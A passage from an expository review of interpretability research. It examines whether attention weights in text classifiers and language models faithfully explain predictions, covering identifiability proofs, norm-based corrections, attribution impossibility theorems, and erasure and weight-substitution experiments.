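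Because the researchers generated the data, they could count how often the foreground segment received the largest weight. In simple artificial tasks with nine segments, models reached 100% accuracy while focusing correctly only about 67% to 70% of the time. They found three ways for this to happen:

- The focus network treated one category's foreground segments as background, but the resulting average was distinctive enough for the classification network to recognize the category anyway.
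- The focus network was too simple to separate foreground from background, and the classification network learned to compensate.
- The classification network was powerful enough to succeed with nearly equal weights, so the focus network had little reason to improve.

The problem was smaller but still present with real images. On mosaics of nine small photographs, the standard model was 95.0% accurate and focused correctly 79.8% of the time. Replacing softmax with sparsemax, a function that can set weights to exactly zero, raised the rate of correct focus to 91.4% without reducing accuracy. Adding a penalty for widely spread weights barely changed that rate.

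A large weight on a background segment may still be faithful, since the model may have used that segment. Pandey and colleagues instead measured whether attention falls on the evidence that determines the correct answer. Hospital records are also much messier than their setup, which assumes that a single segment determines the category and that background segments are independent. Even so, if accuracy does not guarantee correct focus under these favorable conditions, a hospital can't infer from its classifier's accuracy that the weights fall on the relevant passage.

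### Different weights with the same output

In the three-word review, weights of 0.25 on "film", 0.555 on "delightful" and 0.195 on "dull" also give a score of 0.16. The weight on "film" can take any value from 0 to about 0.97 if the other two weights change to keep the score at 0.16. It is therefore impossible to work out from the output which weights produced it.

Brunner and colleagues proved a similar result for the attention heads of transformers. It concerns the whole vector that a head produces, which is a much stricter requirement than keeping a single score the same. Let $d_s$ be the number of tokens and $d_v$ the head dimension, meaning the number of values through which the head passes each token's vector. The proof has five steps:

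1. For one output position, write the head's weights as a row $a$ of $d_s$ numbers. The output is $aT$, where each row of the matrix $T$ is one token's transformed vector.
2. Every row of $T$ has passed through only $d_v$ values. The rows therefore contain at most $d_v$ independent directions, however long the text is.
3. If there are more tokens than independent directions, some nonzero combination $\tilde a$ of the rows cancels out, so $\tilde a T = 0$. Adding it to the weights changes nothing, because $(a + \tilde a)T = aT$. All such combinations together form the null space, which has at least $d_s - d_v$ dimensions.
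4. The new weights must still add up to 1, so the entries of $\tilde a$ must add up to 0. This condition removes at most one dimension and leaves at least $d_s - d_v - 1$.
5. The new weights must not be negative. Softmax makes all the original weights positive, so multiplying $\tilde a$ by a small enough positive number $\lambda$ keeps every entry of $a + \lambda \tilde a$ positive. Every smaller $\lambda$ works too, which gives infinitely many sets of weights.

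The head dimension in BERT is 64, so for a text of 128 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output or anything the model computes from it. For 512 tokens, there are at least 447 such directions. The same argument applies to the three-word example, where $d_s = 3$ and $d_v = 1$ leave one direction.

The proof holds the token vectors fixed and lets someone choose the weights freely. A real head calculates its weights by comparing a query vector with a key vector for each token, and may be unable to produce most of the alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) criticizes the proof for ignoring this step and shows that the size of the key vectors matters as well. (Researchers have also searched for alternative weights in trained models, which is a more direct test of what a model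 can do.)

The model computes a single set of weights for each text and uses it in the calculation, so the existence of other weights does not make the actual ones unfaithful. The proof supports the narrower criticism that part of the pattern in a long document's heatmap may have no effect on the output.

Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the component of the weights that lies in the null space, and called the remainder effective attention. On Wikipedia passages, effective attention matched the original weights for texts under 64 tokens and diverged as the texts grew longer. It also did not show the peak that the original weights had in the middle layers, on a token that only separates passages.

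Effective attention can be negative, so its values can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights positive and adding up to 1. Neither correction includes the evidence each word gives for a category, so neither would show that "delightful" and "dull" support opposite categories.

### Correcting for the size of the vectors

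A simpler correction also considers the vectors that the weights multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote a head's output as $\sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s vector after the head's linear transformations. A large weight on a very short vector adds little to this sum, so they measured each token's contribution by the length, or norm, of its weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$.

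In BERT, this greatly changed the results for separator tokens and punctuation. Previous studies had found surprisingly large weights on separators. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors for these tokens were usually short when the weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the contributions were small. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, while its attention weights had almost no relationship with word frequency. A heatmap of the weights alone would not show that BERT reduces the contribution of common words in this way.

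The correction is smaller for ordinary tokens. Their weights and vector lengths were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), and the lengths across all tokens typically varied by about 22% around the average. Without separators and punctuation, a head's heatmap may therefore be reasonably close to the norm-based version.

In the three-word example, the norms would be 0.06, 0.60 and 0.50. They correctly rank "film" last, but they don't show that "dull" counts against the category. With longer vectors, a vector with a large norm may also point in a direction that the output layer ignores, or two such vectors may cancel each other out. Kobayashi and colleagues rewrote the formula for a head without approximation, but the formula describes that head's output, not the classifier's final decision.

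### Attention, gradients and deletion in a small transformer

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared attention with two other kinds of explanation by deriving formulas for all of them in the same model. The model is a transformer with one layer and several heads, followed by a linear output layer. For a single head, the gradient of the score with respect to the input vector $e_t$ of token $t$ is

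$$\nabla_{e_t} S = a_t\left[\, W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{s_t - S}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_k^\top q \,\right].$$

The matrix $W_v$ produces the vector that attention averages, $W_k$ produces the key, $W_\ell$ is the output layer, $q$ is the query and $d$ is the length of the key. The first term in the brackets describes how a small change to the token alters its evidence. The second describes how the change alters the attention weight, and contains the same difference between $s_t$ and $S$ as the removal formula.

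The factor $a_t$ multiplies the whole expression, which helps explain why attention and gradients correlate. The correlation is loose partly because the terms in the brackets depend on the output layer and can be negative, so a token with a large attention weight may have a small or negative gradient.

The other comparison was with LIME, a method that repeatedly replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. The linear model's coefficient for each word serves as the explanation. For a single head, Lopardo and colleagues showed that the coefficient is approximately

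$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,\bigl(a_t s_t - a'_t s'_t\bigr),$$

where $a'_t$ and $s'_t$ are the weight and evidence that the placeholder would have in the same position. If the placeholder contributes nothing, LIME ranks words by weight times evidence. A word with no evidence gets a coefficient near zero even if its attention weight is large.

The gradient formula is exact for this model. The LIME formula assumes many random replacements, a long document without repeated words, an even longer maximum input length, and limits on the size of the scores and vectors. In experiments, the LIME formula also worked for documents of a few dozen tokens and for some with repeated words. Both formulas describe a one-layer model, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that errors could accumulate in deeper models.

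They conclude that gradients and LIME are more useful than attention weights. The formulas show that both methods capture parts of the calculation that attention weights omit, but this doesn't make them accurate. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that a single-layer transformer cannot score texts of every length by adding up a fixed number for each token. An additive model would give "dull dull" twice the score of "dull", but attention averages the tokens' vectors, and the average of two identical vectors is the same vector. LIME's linear model therefore has a different form from the model it explains.

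### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley values and integrated gradients, two methods an auditor might use instead of attention, can do no better than random guessing at showing how a model responds to changes near a given input. Both methods have a stronger mathematical basis than attention. Shapley values, which the SHAP software estimates, average the effect of adding a feature over all possible combinations of the other features. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, or baseline, to the actual input.

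The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature receives the value it would get on its own. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. Finally, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behavior of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks can.

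Suppose someone uses only a feature's attribution value to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "the output responds to this feature" and "it does not". Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all the models that respond, of recognizing that they do. Let specificity be the corresponding probability for models that don't respond. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

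Flipping a coin achieves a total of exactly 1.

A model $f$ with one feature, input 1 and baseline 0 shows why. Completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. If $f$ rises from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and then stays flat, the attribution is 1 even though small changes near the input have no effect on the output. If $f$ instead falls from 1 to 0 by the halfway point and then climbs back to 1, the attribution is 0 even though the output changes steeply near the input. The proof extends this idea by changing the model far from the input to produce any attribution without altering its behavior near the input.

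The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but none containing text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

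The theorem does not directly cover the effect of deleting a word, because its proof assumes features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it would extend to features with more than a few possible values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. Completeness can still mislead about the effect of deletion. Suppose a classifier assigns the aneurysm code if at least one of two mentions is present. Deleting either mention alone changes nothing, but the two Shapley values must add up to 1, so each mention gets 0.5.

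The theorem does not apply to attention weights, because they add up to 1 whatever the model's output. This is no advantage, since reversing the sign of $\beta$ reverses the decision without changing the weights.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model responds to any of ten features. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. With text, a narrow enough question can take far fewer queries. Checking whether changing "she" to "he" in one job application affects the classifier's output takes only two runs.

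*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable across different versions of a model, and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they closely track one another. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose "pseudoaneurysm" and "embolization" nearly always appear together in a hospital's summaries. Two training runs could produce equally accurate classifiers, one relying more on "pseudoaneurysm" and the other on "embolization". The ranking must then change between the classifiers, be wrong about one of them, or leave the two words unordered.

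The theorem does not rule out a faithful ranking for the one classifier a hospital uses, but that ranking may no longer be correct after retraining.

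## Experiments that rank and remove inputs

The formulas show why a word's attention weight can differ from its importance, but how much they differ in a trained classifier depends on the values it has learned and has to be measured. In 2019, Jain and Wallace checked whether attention ranks the words of a document in the same order as gradients and deletion do. The same year, Serrano and Smith removed the items with the largest weights and recorded whether the classification changed. Both teams found a real but weak connection between attention weight and importance. Later tests on language models have made it harder to say how weak the connection is, because the result depends on the method of removal.

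### Attention compared with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers for seven two-category tasks. Some were everyday tasks, such as telling favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones or hockey posts from baseball posts. Two used hospital discharge summaries from the MIMIC database. In one, the classifier had to recognize summaries with the diagnosis code for diabetes, and in the other it had to tell acute from chronic anemia.

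The experiments used two main encoders. With the recurrent encoder, every vector can contain information from the whole document. The averaging encoder computes each vector from a single word, and only the attention layer combines the words.

For each test document, they calculated Kendall's tau between the attention weights and two measures of word importance. One ranked words by gradient, with the attention weights held fixed, and the other deleted one word at a time. The table shows the average tau for each task, or a range where the two categories had different averages.

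| Task | Average length (tokens) | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Gradients, averaging encoder | Deletion, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB film reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
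| AG News (business or world) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| MIMIC diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| MIMIC anemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

With the recurrent encoder, most correlations between attention and gradients lay between 0.35 and 0.47, which means that about 68% to 74% of word pairs had the same order in both rankings. For hockey and baseball, only 54% to 57% did. That classifier had an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 0.94, so good performance doesn't mean that the attention ranking will match other measures of importance.

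The correlation varied less among long documents. Its standard deviation was 0.06 to 0.08 for diabetes summaries, compared with about 0.2 for film-review sentences. The correlation was statistically significant for every diabetes summary, but in a text of nearly 2,000 words even a weak correlation is significant. At a tau of 0.38, attention and gradients rank more than half a million of the 1.7 million word pairs in an average summary in opposite orders.

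Most of those pairs may consist of words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that such words could lower tau, and that agreement might be strong among the few most important words. But they give two reasons to doubt that this explains the low figures. Irrelevant words should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion, yet on average tau was more than 0.2 higher between those two measures than between attention and deletion. Noise from irrelevant words also can't explain why attention did so much better with the averaging encoder.

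The second reason is the stronger one, and the classifier's formula supports it. Let $x_t$ be the input vector of word $t$. As before, $S$ is the score, $a_i$ is the attention weight at position $i$ and $s_i$ is the evidence there. With fixed weights, the gradients are

$$\text{averaging: } \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = a_t \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \text{recurrent: } \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_t}.$$

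In the averaging encoder, a word affects the score only through its own position, so its attention weight multiplies its whole gradient. The recurrent encoder carries each word's influence to every position, so the weight at the word's own position is only one of many that affect its gradient.

Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or deletion as the correct answer. Both measures have a clear meaning but can be hard to interpret in a nonlinear network, and Jain and Wallace concede that how high the correlation should be is subjective. They also suggest that attention agrees better with the other measures when a few words strongly indicate a category, as with drug reactions and diabetes. Their averages support this only in part, since for diabetes the correlation with gradients was lower for summaries with the code (0.38) than for those without it (0.47).

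### Removing the item with the largest weight

Serrano and Smith tested the top of the ranking, the part a user sees first. They trained 24 classifiers, using six designs on each of four datasets. Three datasets contained reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, which the classifiers sorted by rating into five or ten classes. The fourth contained Yahoo Answers questions on ten topics.

Half of the classifiers were hierarchical, with a final attention layer that weighs sentences. The others were flat, with a single attention layer over all the words. Each type came with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that combines only close neighbors, or no encoder.

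Serrano and Smith ran their erasure test at the final attention layer. This test is easier to pass than Jain and Wallace's deletion test because the weight only has to reflect the importance of a vector, not of a word. They rescaled the remaining weights, which kept the average vector from shrinking toward zero in a way it never did in training.

For each document, they removed the item with the largest weight and, separately, another item chosen at random. They measured the effect with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original class probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

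$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k / m_k)$ adds up over the classes $k$. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and about 0.69 if the new ones share no class with the old.

In the vast majority of documents, removing the item with the highest attention weight changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item. But the difference was often tiny, and it grew clearly only when the two items' weights differed by more than about 0.4.

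They also counted decision flips, where a removal changes the predicted class. The table gives the percentage of documents in which each removal, on its own, caused a flip in the hierarchical classifiers with recurrent encoders.

| Dataset | Only the top item | Only the random item | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | ≈1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
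| Amazon | 7.6 | ≈2.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | ≈1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was the removal of the top item in about 75% to 90% of cases, so the weights help to find influential items. Yet removing the top item left the decision unchanged in 86% to 91% of documents. Serrano and Smith were surprised by how little the removals mattered, because the items were whole sentences and the documents averaged only 4 to 16 of them.

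Part of the explanation is that removing the top sentence does not always remove the evidence. Other sentences may repeat it, or the encoder may have copied it into their vectors. In either case, the top sentence may well have influenced the classifier, but a user who concludes that the decision depended on it will usually be wrong.

### How many removals it takes to change a decision

Removing a single item can't distinguish a document with redundant evidence from one where the highest attention weights are on the wrong items. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items cumulatively, starting at the top of the ranking, until the decision flipped. If the ranking is good, this should take few removals. In the three-word review, removing words in order of attention would start with "film", which has no effect, although removing "delightful" alone reverses the decision.

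Ideally, Serrano and Smith would have compared each result with the smallest set of items that flips the decision. Finding that set means trying every combination, which is impractical for long documents, so they used three other rankings instead. One was random, one ordered items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and one ordered them by that gradient multiplied by the weight. If removing items in one of these orders flips the decision with fewer removals, the set found using attention weights is not the smallest. They left out documents with only one item and those whose classification never changed, even with every item removed.

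Removing inputs in order of attention weight often flipped the decision sooner than removing them in random order. But in 10 of the 16 classifiers with encoders, ranking by gradient took fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient ranking took fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight often took slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

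Some of this advantage probably comes from the gradient's sign, which attention weights lack. The gradient ranking puts items that support the predicted class first, whereas attention may give a large weight to an item that counts against it. Removing such an item strengthens the decision, so more items must be removed before it flips. The criticism of the heatmap is still fair, because users normally take a dark word as support for the decision.

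However, in 14 of the 24 classifiers, removing the top item in the gradient ranking flipped fewer decisions than removing the item with the largest attention weight. The gradient ranking's overall lead must therefore have come from documents that needed several removals. In all 24 classifiers, removing the top item in the product ranking flipped more decisions than removing attention's top item, so the product ranking is a better choice than either plain ranking for a developer who wants to highlight one decisive item.

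In many of the classifiers, every ranking required removing a surprisingly large number of items to change the decision. For some combinations of classifier and ranking, the typical document kept its classification until nearly all the items were gone. This is most striking in the flat classifiers, where attention usually covers hundreds of words but gives only a few of them large weights. Changing the decision often required removing many words with weights too small to show clearly on a heatmap. An explanation that listed every removed word would be too long to help a coder, even if it were accurate.

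### Classifiers without an encoder

Among the flat classifiers, decisions flipped after far fewer removals with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and after fewer still with no encoder. On Amazon reviews, for example, the flat classifier without an encoder needed more than half of the words removed in at most 12.4% of documents, whichever ranking Serrano and Smith used. In such classifiers, attention generally ranked items at least as well as gradients did, although ranking by the product of the two often required fewer removals.

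This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging encoder, even though the two teams measured different things. A vector's attention weight is much more informative about a word when the vector contains only that word. Without an encoder, random removals also changed decisions sooner, so some of the early flips show only that those classifiers' decisions were easier to change. But that can't explain why attention then did as well as gradients.

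A developer who wants more informative weights could leave out the encoder. In Serrano and Smith's classifiers, this lowered accuracy compared with a recurrent encoder, by amounts ranging from 1.5 percentage points on Yahoo Answers to 6.4 points on Amazon. A hospital might accept a 1.5-point loss to get highlights that its coders can use. But an encoder-free classifier also has trouble with phrases such as "no evidence of aneurysm", where the meaning depends on the combination of words.

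Serrano and Smith list several limits to their results. They studied only review and topic classification, and only the last attention layer. They also defined importance by the predicted class, so an item that strongly supported the second most likely class could count as unimportant. They did not test transformers, whose many attention heads may behave differently.

### Removing the highlight or keeping only the highlight

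Researchers have since tended to test the highlighted passage as a whole. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, proposed two measures for this purpose. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted part. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j,$$

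where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlight. High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence when the highlighted words disappear. Low sufficiency, despite the name, is the good result, because it means that the highlighted words alone keep the confidence close to its original level.

Suppose a classifier gives the aneurysm code a probability of 0.90. If the probability falls to 0.40 without the highlighted passage, comprehensiveness is 0.50. If the passage alone gives 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. If the summary mentions the pseudoaneurysm in four places and the highlight covers only one, removing the highlight may leave the probability unchanged and comprehensiveness at 0, while sufficiency can still be 0.05. Readers can detect this redundant evidence by comparing the two scores, but not from comprehensiveness alone.

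Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also suit different users. A coder who wants to know whether the classifier had enough relevant evidence needs only good sufficiency. An auditor needs comprehensiveness as well, because a highlight that covers a job applicant's qualifications may be sufficient even though the classifier also used the applicant's sex. DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

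### When erased text no longer resembles real text

The main objection to erasure tests is that they give the model texts unlike any in its training data. A classifier trained on full discharge summaries may behave erratically when given only "pseudoaneurysm coil embolization". The probability it assigns might then fall because the text is strange, regardless of what the removed words contributed. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites earlier work by Hase and colleagues that found this problem in the standard measures.

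The objection doesn't affect all the experiments equally. When Jain and Wallace deleted one word from a 179-word film review, the text stayed nearly normal, and their gradient ranking removes nothing. Serrano and Smith's results are more vulnerable where the decision flipped only after many vectors had been removed, because the average of the few that remained may be very different from the averages the output layer received in training. Their comparison between rankings is safer, since cumulative removal distorts the input under every ranking, though not necessarily to the same degree.

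Basu and Chakraborty address the problem by comparing each highlight with random highlights of the same size. If removing most of a text causes damage by itself, the random highlights should suffer too. They first calculate how much of the prediction a highlight preserves:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{highlight}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its prediction, and NSR stands for normalized score retention. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, an empty text 0.50, and the highlighted words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72. The highlight therefore preserves 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the full text's gain over the empty text. They then repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of words. If the highlight does better than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

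They also vary how they remove the other words. Deletion takes them out, while retrieval infill replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding a list of words that give away the category. Infill keeps the text at its normal length, but the new words may add their own signals. In the example, infill reduces the share of the prediction preserved from 79% to 39% and the win rate from 92% to 68%.

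### Language models compared with random highlights

Basu and Chakraborty ran this test on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. The models classified film reviews, news topics and pairs of sentences from four English datasets. Each highlight was the 20% of tokens with either the most attention, averaged over all layers and heads, or the largest gradients. Basu and Chakraborty called a method faithful for a given model and dataset if its win rate was above 60%, and anti-faithful, meaning worse than random, if it was below 50%.

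Attention's win rate varied widely across the 28 combinations of model and dataset. It was above 60% with both removal methods in 11 combinations and below 50% with both in four. For IMDB reviews, Qwen 2.5 reached 95% with deletion and 96% with infill, while GPT-2 reached 44% and 38%. The 60% threshold is low, because a highlight with that win rate preserves the prediction better than a random fifth of the text only three times out of five.

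In five of the 28 cases, switching the removal method moved attention's win rate across the 55% mark that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, from 86% with deletion to 43% with infill. A hospital that wants an error rate for its highlights could therefore reach opposite conclusions from two reasonable tests. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a disagreement as real uncertainty. This is sensible, although two tests can also agree because they share a fault.

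Gradients did worse than attention. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method were anti-faithful, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In several short film reviews, the gradient method ranked "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous". These results weaken any general claim that gradients are the better guide, and support Jain and Wallace's warning against treating them as the correct answer. They don't overturn the 2019 results for recurrent classifiers, because the models tested here were language models following instructions or completing prompts.

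The wording of the prompt also mattered. Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 the same film-review task with five prompts, and attention's win rate ranged from 43% to 73%. An institution that rewrites its prompt after testing its highlights would need to test them again, even if the model hasn't changed.

They also tested BERT, which is closer to a conventional text classifier. For each example, they checked whether the attention highlight preserved the prediction significantly better than random highlights did. Attention passed in 33% of IMDB reviews and in none of the examples from the other four datasets. The zeros overstate attention's failure because, with 100 random sets per example and a correction for testing up to 500 examples at once, a highlight can count as significant only if dozens of others also rank at or near the top of their comparisons. Still, the test gives little support for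 relying on a BERT heatmap for a single decision.

Agreement with human annotations did not help to identify the faithful highlights. For three language models, Basu and Chakraborty measured the correlation between the highlights' win rates and their overlap with the words that people had marked as evidence. It was below 0.04 for each model. They had enough examples to detect a correlation of about 0.14 fairly reliably, so a weaker one could exist. But even a correlation of 0.14 would be little help to a physician who judges a highlight by whether it looks medically sensible.

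Basu and Chakraborty also applied both their method and comprehensiveness to language models' written reasoning, removing whole steps instead of words. The two methods disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of these the favorable verdict came from comprehensiveness. Many of the highlighted steps had comprehensiveness scores above 0.65, but random steps scored about as high. The exact number of disagreements depends on the cutoffs that Basu and Chakraborty chose, but whatever the cutoffs, a large drop in the model's score means little until one knows how large a drop random removals cause.

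### Adding length and direction to the weights

Another recent test compares attention with measures that use more of the model's calculation. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose scoring a token by its attention weight, the length of its vector and the vector's direction:

$$c = \alpha \cdot \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, v)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight, $v$ is the token's transformed vector and $o$ is the output of the attention layer. The cosine is positive if $v$ points partly in the direction of $o$, and negative if it points partly in the opposite direction. These scores add up to 1, like attention weights, but individual scores can be negative. The norm-based correction of Kobayashi and colleagues includes the length of $v$ but not its direction.

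Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using raw attention, two versions of the norm-based correction and the size of their own score. They then set the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked vectors to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the models predicted the text. Raw attention was the least faithful measure on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Adding the vectors' length to raw attention improved the results, and adding their direction improved them further. The order was similar when they tested how well one model kept its accuracy on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

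The best-performing measure was Cunningham and Muça Cirone's own, so an independent replication would be valuable. Setting vectors to zero in every layer also puts the model in an unusual state, though this applies to all four measures. Attention came last even though one design decision probably favored it. Language models often give large weights to the first token in a text, even though it carries little meaning, and removing it does disproportionate damage. Cunningham and Muça Cirone never removed such tokens in the main test, because doing so especially hurts the results of attention-based measures.

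Their score measures whether a token agrees with the output of an attention layer, but later layers may use that output for or against a category. A high score therefore does not mean that a word supported the decision.

### Increasing the attention on certain words

Removing a word removes both its content and the attention it receives. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried to separate the two by increasing attention without changing the text. They studied function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) in language models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. To increase the attention weights of these tokens, they added a constant to the tokens' scores before softmax in every layer and head.

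At the strongest setting, average attention on the function tokens rose by 16% to 24%. If more attention made these tokens more useful, the models should have made better use of earlier text. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The larger Llama model got worse, but Dangal and Shakya had only two runs for it and regard the result as preliminary.

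Dangal and Shakya found that replacing prepositions in OPT's input usually worsened its predictions more than replacing the same number of random content words. They conclude that function tokens such as prepositions contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive.

This goes further than the experiment supports. Average performance could show no effect even if many individual predictions got better or worse, and a model may already give these tokens about the right amount of attention. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, whereas many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more. The experiment is good evidence that adding attention does not reliably make a word more useful, but it doesn't test whether the words with the largest weights are the important ones, and it involves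 predicting text rather than classifying it.

Another of Dangal and Shakya's results is evidence against the claim they use it to support, that a fall in attention with distance does not predict recall. In a test of whether models could recall the right name from earlier text, OPT ranked it above three distractors in 84.0% of trials at a distance of 80 tokens, compared with 58.5% for the smaller Llama model. Attention also fell less steeply with distance in OPT, so in this comparison the model that kept more of its attention on distant tokens had better recall.

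## Experiments that substitute other attention weights

Erasure tests change what goes into a classifier's weighted average. Other experiments keep the encoder's vectors fixed and change only the weights, to test whether very different attention weights would have given the same prediction. If they would have, it is questionable whether the original weights can be the reason for it.

Jain and Wallace give the example of a review that calls a film a waste of time. Their recurrent classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being favorable, and "waste" stood out in the attention heatmap. They found other weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the probability at 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting the attended words as an explanation is misleading.

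### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Their first test shuffled each document's weights among its words 100 times. The large weight on "waste" might land on "the", for example. To measure the effect on the output, they used the total variation distance between the old probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

With two categories, this distance is the change in the probability of either one, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 gives a distance of 0.20. Jain and Wallace recorded the median distance over the 100 shuffles, which was 0.006 for the review above. Shuffling nearly equal weights would change little, but the median was also small for many documents in which one word had a large weight.

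The second test searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that change the output by no more than 0.01. It measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which reaches its maximum of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when no word has weight in both sets. If two sets agree exactly on some words and put the rest of their weight on different ones, the divergence is 0.69 times the share of weight that moved, so moving half of the weight gives about 0.35.

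The search adjusted several candidate sets of weights at once, moving them away from the original weights and from each other, with a penalty for changing the output beyond the limit. For many documents, it found weights whose distance from the originals was close to the 0.69 ceiling. Documents with one dominant weight were only slightly harder to manipulate.

When a classifier is confident, its score can change a lot without moving the probability by more than the limit of 0.01. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6, and any score below −3.9 stays within the limit. At a probability of 0.50, the score can move by only 0.04. Some of the freedom that Jain and Wallace found to change attention weights may therefore come from confident predictions, where large score changes from any cause barely affect the probability.

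Diabetes was an exception. When a discharge summary had the diabetes code, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace again point to the few words that strongly indicate diabetes, and suggest that the probability drops when these words get too little weight. For summaries without the code, the weights could change almost completely with little effect on the output. The reason for a negative prediction is presumably that such words are missing, which a heatmap can't show. A coder therefore has better grounds for trusting the heatmap behind an assigned diabetes code than the one behind a decision not to assign it.

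### Two objections

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that these tests don't support Jain and Wallace's conclusion. Their first objection is that training adjusts the component that computes attention weights together with the encoder and the output layer, so each comes to depend on the others. Jain and Wallace disconnected the weights from that component and chose new ones for each document separately. They did not show that any trained model would produce the new weights, and they acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce them.

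The second objection is that attention is meant to provide "an explanation", not "the explanation", so the existence of an alternative explanation does not make the original false. A two-category classifier reduces an average IMDB review of 179 words to a single number, and many combinations of 179 weights lead to the same number.

This is correct, but users of a heatmap normally also infer that the prediction depended on where the attention fell. The prediction for the "waste of time" review evidently did not depend on it.

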